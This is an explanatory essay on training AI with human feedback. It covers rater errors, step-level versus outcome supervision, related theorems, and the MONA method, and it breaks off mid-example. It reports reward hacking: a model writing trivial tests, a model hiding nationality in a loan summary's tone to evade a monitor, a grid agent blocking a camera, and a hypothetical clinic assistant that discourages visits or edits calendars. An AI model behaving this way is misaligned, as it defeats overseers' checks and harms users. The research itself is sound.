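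Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they hold the same false belief as the user. If the second reason is common, flattery should be worse when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, as with a thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

They also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the example above, this change subtracts exactly 1 from the reward of each agreeing response, which brings agreement back to 10%. To apply it, a company needs an automatic way to detect when a user is wrong and the response agrees, and training may then favor responses that the detector misclassifies.

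### How much would better raters help?

None of this happens if raters judge every response correctly, and the harm is small if their errors are small. Let $v$ be the true value of a response, $s$ the rater's score, and $e = s - v$ the error. Let $b$ be the best response and $t$ the top-rated one. Then the loss from choosing $t$ is

$$v(b) - v(t) = \big[s(b) - s(t)\big] + \big[e(t) - e(b)\big] \le |e(t)| + |e(b)|$$

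because the first bracket cannot be positive if $t$ has the highest score. So the loss is at most the sum of the sizes of the rater's errors on the two responses. In the cough example, the limit is 0.45 and the actual loss only 0.2, because rest also had a lead of 0.25 to give away.

Only the difference between the errors matters, so a rater who overrates every response by 5 does no harm. The bound holds for any number of candidates, but it is less reassuring when a model can produce a great many, since the winning response $t$ is then likely to be one that the rater misjudges badly. A rater who is accurate on typical responses may not be accurate on $t$.

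Lang and colleagues show that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ if the rater knows exactly which policy produced the behaviour, knows how the world works and reasons perfectly. They call this case unrealistic. The policy also changes during training, so expectations that fitted an earlier version of the model may no longer be accurate.

Scepticism is an easier defence. A rater who gives no weight to "you will be fine" removes the reward for writing it. But marking every response down by the same proportion doesn't change which one comes top, so raters have to be most sceptical where they know least. In the example with ten responses, a rater who realised that the five pieces of unusual advice differed only in how good they looked would score them all at −1 and never choose one. Too much suspicion also causes problems, as the CUDA agent that gambled openly and the NumPy agent with its long log both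 illustrate.

Trying harder may not be enough to make raters accurate. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators more for correct verdicts. The students who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's and wrote slightly more tests, but their error rate was higher, at 46% compared with 31%. Information made a bigger difference in Chandna and colleagues' reruns. With the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing while the stories were cut short and hidden from the judge, but reached 72% once both the model and the judge could read them in full.

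## Is it better to reward correct steps or correct results?

For some tasks, a computer can check the final answer or a person can check each step, so developers don't have to rely on a rater's impression of the whole response. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom, which leaves 1/4. The answer is right, but the step is wrong, since the same rule would turn 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. Outcome supervision, which gives feedback on the final result, rewards this solution in full. Process supervision, which gives feedback on each step, marks the crossing-out as a mistake.

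Despite its name, outcome supervision checks part of the response, such as the answer 1/4, and not the consequences. Those come later, when somebody uses the answer, perhaps to work out a dose of medicine. Checking the answer is enough only if a correct answer is all that people want, or if it reliably leads to what they want. There is no answer key for the user with the cough. A company could ask doctors to write one, but it would contain the doctors' expectations about coughs.

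### What the early experiments found

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two approaches on primary-school maths problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). One model wrote many solutions to each problem and trained on those that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate solutions that people had written out, a form of process supervision that uses examples rather than ratings. In the test, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer.

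| What the model learned from | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| People's written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The models were about equally good at reaching the correct answer, but the one trained on answers reached it through faulty reasoning more often. In one problem about face masks, it reached the correct total of 12 after explaining that "there are 2 days in a day". The rates of faulty reasoning are rough because raters often disagreed. When both raters had to see a mistake for it to count, the rate was 7.9% for the model trained on answers and 4.8% for the other. When one rater was enough, the rates were 31.7% and 18.0%.

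Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Although it was trained without step labels, its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with the correctness of the final answers only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the reward model than working out the answer. When they used this model to choose among the imitating model's solutions, faulty reasoning fell from 11.4% to 4.4%, close to the 3.5% they got with a reward model trained on step labels. But they warn against generalising from maths, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other areas, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, for example when a model manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

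OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) then tested harder problems with much more feedback, using about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these labels chose one of many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and 78.2% of its choices were correct. On recent school science and maths exams, where it chose among 100 solutions per question, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

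These two reward models had been trained on different sets of solutions, so the comparison was not quite fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore used their large step-trained model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on identical solutions. Step labels still worked better than outcome labels, whether the outcome labels came from an answer key or from the large model itself. Because the step labels stopped at the first mistake, they added information only for incorrect solutions, by showing where each one went wrong. This matters on hard problems, where most solutions contain a mistake and a reward model learns little from a label that only marks the solution as wrong.

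"Let's Verify Step by Step" suggests that the amount of feedback explains why Uesato and colleagues saw so little difference in final answers. In its own data, a few step labels were worth about as much as many answer labels, and the advantage of step labels grew as more were added. The experiments used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The results therefore show that step labels produced a better reward model, but not what a model would learn from being trained on its scores.

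### Training on answers that a computer can check

Step labels are expensive, and developers have since found that they can often do without them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning became increasingly important in training language models after the success of DeepSeek-R1, which learned directly from results. Researchers have since applied reinforcement learning to maths, code, search and the use of software tools. DeepSeek's later V4 model still learns from rules and tests wherever its work is easy to verify. Models can therefore become very good at reaching checkable answers without anyone labelling their steps, but the steps behind those answers may still be unsound, as Uesato and colleagues found.

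Researchers were still working on step-level rewards in 2026, but were more cautious about training on them directly. A model that scores steps is a reward model, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained on its scores can exploit the model's errors without reasoning any better. The same selection effect favours responses that raters overrate.

One remedy is to get the labels from something harder to fool. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a model to judge proofs written in ordinary language, using step labels based on Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The training reward depends on both the share of correct steps the model accepts and the share of incorrect steps it rejects, because a model that accepted every step would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

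For AI agents, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with automatic checks on the type of information each step takes in and produces. Such a check could confirm that a step meant to find a flight date has returned a date, but not that it is the one the user wanted.

### Why the theorems disagree

To see how much more data a learner needs if it sees only results, suppose a task has ten steps, each with a right and a wrong option. A dataset contains solutions in which every option was chosen at random, and each solution is labelled with a single number.

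Suppose a solution has 10 steps, each with one right and one wrong option, and the learner chooses at random. If each solution's score is its number of right steps, solutions with the right option at step 3 average 5.5 and the others average 4.5. A few dozen solutions are usually enough to detect that gap. If the score is instead 1 when every step is right and 0 otherwise, only one solution in 1,024 gets a 1 on average, and the learner gets almost no information until one does. With 20 steps, it would be about one in a million. Labeling each step separately would identify every right option from a single solution.

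In the case where values add up, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that results are nearly as good as step labels. Their method finds step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then trains on these rewards as if somebody had supplied them. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ its value according to the fitted rewards. With high probability,

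$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of labelled solutions, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions considered, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The sign $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

The remaining symbol, $C$, measures how well the data cover what the policy does. It is the largest ratio of how often the policy makes a choice in a given situation to how often the data contain that choice. In the ten-step task, a perfect policy has a $C$ of 2, because each right option appears in half of the solutions. A cruder analysis that compared complete solutions would give a ratio of 1,024.

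Fitted rewards can be badly wrong at individual steps and still match the total for one route, if an error at step 3 cancels one at step 7. But when the data include many routes into and out of the same situation, errors that cancel on one route will usually not cancel on another. Errors that cancel on every route do no harm, because they leave the value of every policy unchanged.

This argument depends on situations recurring. For a language model, the situation normally includes all the text it has written so far, so a situation recurs only if all of that text is repeated. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of coverage then amounts to coverage of complete solutions, and that this measure can grow exponentially with solution length.

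In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculate more exactly how much extra data a learner needs when it sees only the total value of each solution. If that total is the sum of the step values, the learner needs about $H$ times as many solutions for a task with $H$ steps, or roughly 20 times as many for a 20-step task. Comparisons between complete solutions are also enough if they follow the logistic choice model, although the constants get worse. In the version by Jia and colleagues, the bound for comparisons grows exponentially with the range of possible values, because the S-shaped logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends.

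Ren and Xie also prove that when every step has to succeed, any method may need twice as many solutions for each extra step. This holds even if coverage is good and nothing in the environment is random, as in the ten-step task.

In a mathematical proof, for example, every step has to succeed. Training on checked answers still works well, probably because the starting model doesn't choose its steps at random. If it gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, 35% of its solutions succeed, which gives it plenty to learn from. With 100 such steps, about one solution in 38,000 would succeed.

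A long chain also causes problems for developers who do have step labels, if they add the labels up. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) points out that a 100-step solution with 99% accuracy per step has 99 correct steps on average but only a 37% chance of being entirely correct. Lightman and colleagues avoided this problem by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct.

Emadi's main result is that the effect of an early step becomes harder to detect from the final result as more steps follow. For example, a solution might be either on track or off track, with a 5% chance of switching at each later step. A good first step then raises the chance of success by 12 percentage points if 20 steps follow, but by only half a point if 50 follow. To detect the difference at two standard errors, a learner would need about 130 solutions with each kind of first step in the shorter task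 and about 75,000 with each in the longer one. In general, if each step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of the statistical difference between a good and a bad start, measured on a suitable scale, the number of solutions needed grows as $(1/\eta)^k$, where $k$ is the number of steps still to come.

The decay depends on later steps blurring the effect of earlier ones. If every mistake were permanent and no later step introduced a new one, $\eta$ would be 1 and an early mistake would be as easy to detect from the result as a late one. If the only goal is correct results, the decay also does less harm than one might expect from the numbers. When a bad first step lowers the chance of success by half a point, failing to notice it loses only that half point. The loss can still matter, because small losses at many steps add up, and because a better model that made fewer later mistakes would gain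 more from a good start.

| Result | Main assumption | Extra data needed without step labels |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Values add up and the data cover each choice well | At most a power of the number of steps |
| Ren and Xie, values that add up | The same | A factor of about the number of steps |
| Ren and Xie, all steps must succeed | The outcome shows only whether every step succeeded | Can double with each extra step |
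| Emadi | Later steps blur the effects of earlier ones | Grows exponentially with distance from the end |

Related work compares learners that see worked steps with learners that see only answers. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) derives that learners that see only answers need more data by a factor that grows as $n/\log n$ for $n$ steps, or about 6.7 for 20 steps if we ignore constants. According to *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026), when each step determines the next, the amount of data needed to learn from worked steps need not depend on the number of steps, while the amount needed to learn from answers alone can grow in proportion to that number. If the steps are partly random, a learner that sees only answers can need arbitrarily more data than one that sees the steps.

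### Shortcuts that pass the test

More data doesn't help if all of it rewards the same mistake. Crossing out the shared digit gives the right answer for 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A model trained only on these four fractions could get every answer right without learning how to simplify a fraction.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues analyse this kind of failure in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026). They assume that a shortcut predicts the reward so well in training that sound reasoning adds nothing to the prediction, and that the shortcut is much easier to learn. Training on results then favours the shortcut, and the error on new problems depends on how many kinds of problem the training data cover rather than how many examples they contain. Checking steps removes the shortcut if the shortcut can't produce valid steps.

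The argument depends mostly on that last condition, because the crossing-out is easy to catch only when the model writes it down. A model could also use the shortcut privately and then write an ordinary-looking division by 16, which would pass a check of the written steps. A more varied set of problems would catch the shortcut in both cases, because crossing out the 2s in 12/24 gives 1/4 instead of 1/2, whatever steps the model writes.

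### Can checking answers teach a model to check steps?

Fan and colleagues argue that training a model on results can teach it to attend to steps. They gave a language model a problem and someone else's solution. The model reasoned about the solution, labelled each step as valid or invalid, and gave a verdict on the whole solution. It earned a reward of 1 if the verdict was right and 0 otherwise, regardless of its step labels. Going through the steps helps the model reach the right verdict, so the training should strengthen that habit.

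Their theory makes this precise. Let $Z$ be the model's written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ whether the whole solution is correct, $R$ what the model has worked out before it starts to reason, and $P_e$ how often its verdict is wrong. Then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning contributes about the steps. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is the initial uncertainty about the verdict, $H_b(P_e)$ is a penalty for wrong verdicts, and $H(D \mid Y, R)$ is the uncertainty that would remain even given the true label of every step.

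Suppose a solution initially seems as likely to be right as wrong, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the model's verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits from the bound. If the step labels settle the verdict completely, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If the labels leave 0.6 bits of uncertainty about the verdict, the bound falls below zero and no longer guarantees that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

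Fan and colleagues derive four conditions under which the effect should weaken: the model can predict the verdict from superficial features without needing to look at the steps, training fails to make the verdicts accurate, correct steps are only loosely connected with success, or the model is too weak to put useful checks into words. Even a high bound guarantees only that the reasoning contains information about the steps, not that the labels the model prints are correct.

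On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a maths solution, a small model's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong. A published model trained on the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues' dataset scored 56.5, but it started from an older base model, so the kind of label explains only part of the difference. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scored 79.4 with only a prompt.

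The gains were much smaller with agents. The same small model found the first error in 49.1% of tasks, up from 43.7%, and a larger model got slightly worse on one of the four sets of tasks. This fits the condition about loose connections, since an agent can make a pointless search and still finish its job. It also suggests that the method will help least with work such as medical advice, where the outcome may not reflect how sound the recommendation was.

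### What does a step label measure?

A step can be correct in the sense that it follows from what came before, or in the sense that it makes success more likely. Steps often meet only one of these definitions. Writing $x = x$ in the middle of an algebra problem is valid but brings the answer no closer. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 is invalid but gives the right answer, 1/4, so a label based on the chance of success would mark the step as correct.

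Human labels in the early experiments reflected both whether a step was correct and whether it helped reach the solution. Uesato and colleagues told raters to mark a step as a major mistake if it was incorrect, or if the model could no longer reach the solution without undoing it, and this second criterion is partly a forecast. Lightman and colleagues counted a step as positive only if it made progress towards the solution, and as neutral if it was merely correct and easy to verify.

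Automatic step labels often rely only on forecasts of whether the solution will succeed. A common method is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and check whether it reaches the right answer. *AutoPSV* (2024) instead trains a model on final answers to estimate the chance of success, and marks a step as an error if that estimate drops too far. When Fan and colleagues gave this method the same 3,200 solutions and a similar small model, it scored 28.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 77.7 for their own method with that model. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) combines a label for the step's validity with a bonus for eventual success, so that the judge learns to predict both.

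Jia and colleagues show that it matters whether a step is rewarded for the chance of success or for how much it changes that chance. They analyse a 2024 method by Setlur and colleagues that rewards each step for progress, meaning its advantage over what a chosen policy would achieve on average. Suppose a model currently begins an algebra problem with a clever substitution half the time and with trial and error the other half, and its overall chance of success is 45%.

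| First step | Model's chance of success from there | Chance after the best next step | Sum of the two chances | Sum of the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 20% | 100% | 1.2 | −0.25 + 0.80 = 0.55 |
| Trial and error | 70% | 70% | 1.4 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

The best plan is to substitute and then take the best next step, which always succeeds. A model rewarded for its chance of success after each step would choose trial and error instead, because it is rewarded twice for being in a promising position. If each step is rewarded for the change in that chance, the rewards add up to the final chance of success minus the 45% that the model started with. Every plan starts at 45%, so the best plan gets the highest total. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the advantage of any policy also favors the best policy, while rewarding the chances can produce a policy that is worse by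 at least a third of the largest possible reward.

The totals are right, but the label on a single step depends on who is expected to finish the solution. The substitution gets −0.25 because the current model usually fails to reach the right answer after it. For an expert who always finishes correctly after substituting, the substitution would get 0 and trial and error −0.3, reversing the order of the two first steps. In maths, developers can measure how often the model succeeds after a step by letting it finish each solution a hundred times and checking the answers.

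Nobody can do that with the cough. Response C, "rest for a week, and see a doctor if you are still coughing", is a plan with two steps, and a rater might have to say whether the week of rest is a good first step. The utilities are the same as before (1 for an easy recovery, 0.6 for a recovery after some trouble, −2 for an untreated illness), and the true risk that the cough is serious is 20%. A rater who expects the user to see a doctor if the cough persists values the week of rest at 0.92, above the 0.6 for seeing a doctor at once. A rater who expects the user to forget the appointment values it at 0.4, which is below 0.6. The two raters agree about the risk and the utilities, but the first would label the step as progress and the second would label it as a mistake.

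## Why might it be safer to judge actions than consequences?

Those two raters disagree only because they have to guess whether the user will keep the appointment. A company could avoid such guesses by waiting a month and rewarding the model for how things turned out. Some researchers think this would be more dangerous than relying on the guesses if the system is very capable.

Suppose a clinic trains a chat assistant and counts a conversation as a success if the user makes no return visit within a month. Users who recover don't come back, so good advice often scores well. But telling people that the queues are terrible, or that doctors can't do anything for a cough, often scores well too. Training on this result reinforces whatever keeps users away, even if nobody at the clinic would have allowed it. If a nurse instead judges each message before anyone acts on it, the assistant gets no extra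 credit for driving patients away unless the nurse thinks the message was a good one to write.

### Approval in place of a goal

Paul Christiano, who later worked on the Atari experiments with human feedback, proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes such an agent as picking the action $a$ that maximises $V(a)$, which is how good its human operator would consider $a$ "upon reflection". The usual alternative is a goal-directed agent, which maximises a utility function written for outcomes. A goal-directed chess program plays the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed one plays the move its operator would rate highest after long thought.

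The approval-directed program misses winning moves that its operator would never recognize as good, but Christiano expected its mistakes to be milder than those of an agent pursuing a goal. If the operator judges carelessly, the program does careless work. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, however, may pursue it very effectively, even against its operator's wishes.

Ought, a research organisation working on AI for reviewing scientific literature, makes a broader case for supervising process instead of outcomes in *The spectrum* (2022). Its idea of process includes more than the steps of a maths solution. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. A process-based business adviser would learn to recommend decisions that a supervisor judges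 good in advance, while an outcome-based one would learn from the returns. Ought expected most systems to fall in between, for example by letting a model trained on returns choose among decisions that a supervisor finds about equally good.

Some outcomes come too late to train on, such as the effects of a policy over thirty years, but people can still judge the reasoning behind the policy. Ought also argues that supervising process is safer, because any measure of success leaves out some of what people care about, and a system that becomes good enough at raising the measure may do so by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. Ought calls supervising process "safety by construction", which is too strong because people can understand every part of a plan and still be wrong about where it leads.

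### Looking one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method called *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an unwanted strategy earns a high total reward through at least two steps, each necessary but not sufficient alone.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest sum of present and expected later rewards:

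$$a_i = \arg\max_{a}\Big( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]\Big)$$

MONA drops the later rewards and adds a forecast:

$$a_i = \arg\max_{a}\big( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)\big)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the action, and the approval $r^A$ is a rater's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The rater makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. In practice, developers split each record of the agent's behaviour into single steps and train on each step separately.

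Suppose the clinic's assistant sends two messages. A nurse scores the first, and the clinic gives the second a reward of 1 if the user doesn't come back.

| First message | Nurse's approval | Chance of no return visit | Total under ordinary training | Score under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about other symptoms | 0.5 | 80% | 1.30 | 0.5 |
| Mentions the long queues | 0.4 | 95% | 1.35 | 0.4 |

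Ordinary training teaches the assistant to mention the queues, while MONA teaches it to ask about symptoms. For MONA to do this, the nurse only has to find the remark about queues a slightly worse message than the question, even if she doesn't realise that the remark keeps ill people away.

Under MONA, the second message could still earn its reward by discouraging the user. Farquhar and colleagues call this single-step reward hacking, and count flattery in a single reply as an example. They consider it easier to catch and less dangerous than multi-step reward hacking, because one step offers fewer ways to mislead a rater and can do less damage. This is only true if the steps are short enough for people to judge.

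RLHF for chatbots already works much like MONA, since companies score each response separately. MONA would make more difference to agents that take many actions before anyone sees a result.

### Cheating in three small worlds

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments they had designed to make cheating possible. Both methods used the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier actions.

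In one environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and its code returned whatever list it received. When the model was trained with MONA, its code sorted the list. This model earned less reward in training but did better on tests the researchers kept back.

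The short horizon does not fully explain this result. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) pointed out to Lindner, one of the method's designers, that trivial tests are also correct, so it was not obvious why MONA would lead a model to avoid them. Lindner replied that the model judging the tests probably scored thorough ones higher, although its instructions covered only validity and correctness. He considers this a fair imitation of a person who can't fully evaluate the tests but finds ten identical ones odd. MONA therefore depends on raters having at least a slight preference for the honest plan.

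In another environment, the model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. The model with ordinary training almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have by using cash flow alone. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and then to base its decision on the tone. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the switch did not affect its score.

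The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model with ordinary training still hid it in the tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The last environment was a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. With MONA, it learned to push one box, and MONA also corrected an agent that had started out cheating. In tests with horizons between those of ordinary training and MONA, when the approval was unreliable, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but this also made it more likely to block the camera.

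### The forecast becomes the target

Ratings partly reflect raters' forecasts of consequences, which makes it harder to learn what the raters value. Marklund and Van Roy's method discards these forecasts, while MONA keeps them and discards the later rewards.

The system can then do better than the rater, but only in ways the rater can recognise. For example, a nurse might know the true risk but send everyone with a cough straight to a doctor, which is worth 0.6. She would also send anyone still coughing after a week to a doctor, so she values a week of rest at 0.92 as a first step, even if she would never have thought to suggest it. An assistant that imitates her achieves 0.6, while one trained on her approval achieves 0.92.

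Farquhar and colleagues prove this in general. If the approval for each action equals the value of letting an expert take over afterwards, then in every state

$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \ge V_{\text{expert}}(s)$$

If the approval instead equals the value of acting optimally from then on, MONA finds the best policy. Both results assume correct forecasts, and the optimist's forecasts aren't guaranteed to be correct.

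Developers could obtain better forecasts, but the more closely approval follows actual results, the more of the original danger returns. The safest option is for raters to ask whether an action would help if they had to finish the task themselves, but this rules out any plan they couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that raters will often do better to judge how useful the action is if the agent continues the task. A prediction market might be more accurate, but in the loan example, traders might correctly predict a high reward from a summary's tone, and the rater would approve the summary without learning why. If the rater waits for the actual result and uses it as approval, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

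The researchers tested one of the riskier options by having an untrained copy of the model finish each loan decision and using the result as the approval. The model started cheating again by writing summaries whose tone influenced the copy's decisions.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal approval in the grid world with approval learned from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated the chances that an action was part of intended behaviour and that it was part of cheating, and the reward was the difference between these estimates.

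| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original researchers released. The last is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely pushes a box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat. Heath also trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so longer training might have produced a competent agent or a cheating one.

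### Good moves that nobody would approve

In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn, but they think this loss is worth accepting when nobody can tell whether a baffling strategy is brilliant or harmful. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. Success in the clinic has no exact definition, so a baffling strategy that prevents return visits could be brilliant or harmful.

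Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example overstates the drawback. Lee did not dismiss Move 37 when he saw it, and commentators began to understand it after some thought. Other surprising moves make sense to a strong player who looks about ten moves ahead, in a game of roughly 200. Lindner replied by drawing the same distinction between judging an idea and inventing it. He often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent although he would not have thought of it.

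To measure how much performance is lost by judging actions rather than consequences, Filan suggested training a Go program on a good amateur's judgments and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur. That would be a useful test, but Go would favor the method in one respect, because the amateur has seen many games end and knows which positions tended to win. A contractor who rates medical advice has rarely had comparable practice.

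### Approval can also be won unfairly

An agent trained with MONA gains nothing in training from arranging high rewards for later steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove this with a causal diagram, but the same proof shows that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the approval it receives for the current step. As with any training on ratings, the assistant can learn to write "you will be fine" because the phrase raises a rater's expectations.

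Filan raised a subtler problem, based on a 2020 argument by Richard Ngo. A rater who imagines the future can approve a harmful plan because its imagined result looks good. Suppose an AI system proposes to set up a company, and the rater correctly predicts that the company will make money but not that it will do so dishonestly. A rater who foresaw neither would have no special reason to approve, and one who foresaw both would refuse, so partial foresight is the most dangerous kind. Lindner agreed that this is a problem and had no general solution, but he thought people probably wouldn't often predict a good result so well while missing how it came about. That seems optimistic for companies and other organisations, whose profits are often much easier to predict than their methods.

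Ordinary mistakes by raters worry the method's designers less. In the discussion below Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post *MONA*, one reader asked whether training would produce actions that look good and achieve nothing. The reply gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive rater might approve a click on the menu link, but would then approve going back and clicking on the booking link, so the agent would be slow rather than useless. The reply also recommended letting raters see the immediate result of each click. This works because the mistake is visible and can be undone at the next step, whereas someone with a serious illness can't undo three weeks of resting.

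MONA also gives no guarantee about what a model does for reasons other than reward. A model could acquire its own goals during training and plan for them, even though training never rewarded such planning. And a series of steps that each look best to people could still end in a result nobody wanted.

### Why companies may reward results anyway

A developer can nearly always improve a system on any one measure by training all its parts on that measure. The parts then lose their distinct meanings, and people can no longer check them separately. Ought calls outcome-based training an "attractor" for this reason, and notes that it has already replaced more structured systems in vision and language. Rejecting changes that make a system harder to understand might keep it process-based, but Ought concedes that this effect is probably much weaker. The growth of reinforcement learning on checkable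 answers since DeepSeek-R1 fits Ought's prediction.

MONA is especially vulnerable to this pressure because it looks worse on the measure a company is using. In the programming experiment, only the tests that the researchers had held back showed that the MONA model was better. A clinic that counted only return visits would judge the MONA assistant less successful. One of the designers declined to speculate about why companies had not adopted the method, but said that MONA often lowers the measured reward and that serious reward hacking was still rare. The designers proposed MONA for future systems whose cheating people could not reliably detect, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. By the time those future systems exist, a company may have built its products around rewarding results.

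### A mistaken rater or an incomplete target

In the clinic, the assistant could choose among the three earlier responses. Users who recover easily don't come back, and neither do users whose illness goes untreated. Users who follow response C return if they are still coughing after a week.

| Response | Value under the true odds | Optimist's approval | No return visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rest | 0.40 | 0.85 | 100% |
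| B: see a doctor | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% |
| C: rest for a week, then see a doctor if needed | 0.92 | 0.98 | 80% |

A scores highest on the target because an untreated illness counts as a success. The optimist favours C, which is also the best response under the true odds. The optimist badly misjudges the risk but still sees that C is as pleasant as A for most users and much better for the rest. But if the assistant can only choose between A and B, the optimist's approval also leads to A.

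If the clinic could measure everything that mattered about each user's health a month later, rewarding consequences would be safer than relying on the optimist's approval. The results would reveal the 20% risk, and the assistant would learn to prefer B to A regardless of what the optimist believed. If it were trained on the optimist's approval instead, it would repeat the same mistake until the optimist's belief changed.

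With the incomplete target, a more capable assistant can do more harm. If it can edit the clinic's calendar, it could raise its score by making appointments hard to find or by recording a returning patient as a new one. Under one-step approval, these actions would score well only if they looked acceptable to a rater who could see them, and the optimist's error about coughs gives the assistant no reason to edit the calendar.

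The clinic could also correct the optimist without rewarding any message for its results, by telling raters that one lasting cough in five is serious. But it would need to choose the source of that figure carefully. If it counted serious illnesses only among the assistant's users who came back, an assistant that discouraged visits would make coughs look safer than they are, and raters would then approve more advice to rest.

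## Does showing raters the consequences solve the problem?

Telling raters how often a lasting cough is serious corrects one belief. A company could go further and show raters what happened after each response before asking which was better. Raters give foresight feedback before they know the consequences and hindsight feedback afterwards. Waiting a month to rate every conversation about a cough would be slow, and letting people come to harm in order to collect ratings would be hard to defend. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed simulating the consequences, in a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

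### Why a wrong simulation can still help

After a conversation, the user is in some state of mind $z$, which includes whatever they now believe, and the world is in some state $s$, such as the cough being serious. Let $U(s, z)$ be the utility the user can expect from there. It depends on $z$ because people act on their beliefs. The foresight value averages this utility over the states of the world as the user or rater sees them, and the hindsight value averages it over the states as a simulator sees them:

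$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s, z)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}\big[U(s, z)\big]$$

Here $b$ stands for the person's beliefs after reading the response, and $W$ for the simulator's probabilities. A response can raise the foresight value just by making $b$ more optimistic. It cannot change $W$, as long as the simulator sets the state of the world without using the conversation, so it can raise the hindsight value only by changing what the user does.

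In the cough example, the words "you will be fine" raised the optimist's score, even though users rest either way. Suppose a simulator estimates the risk of untreated illness at 10% when it is really 20%.

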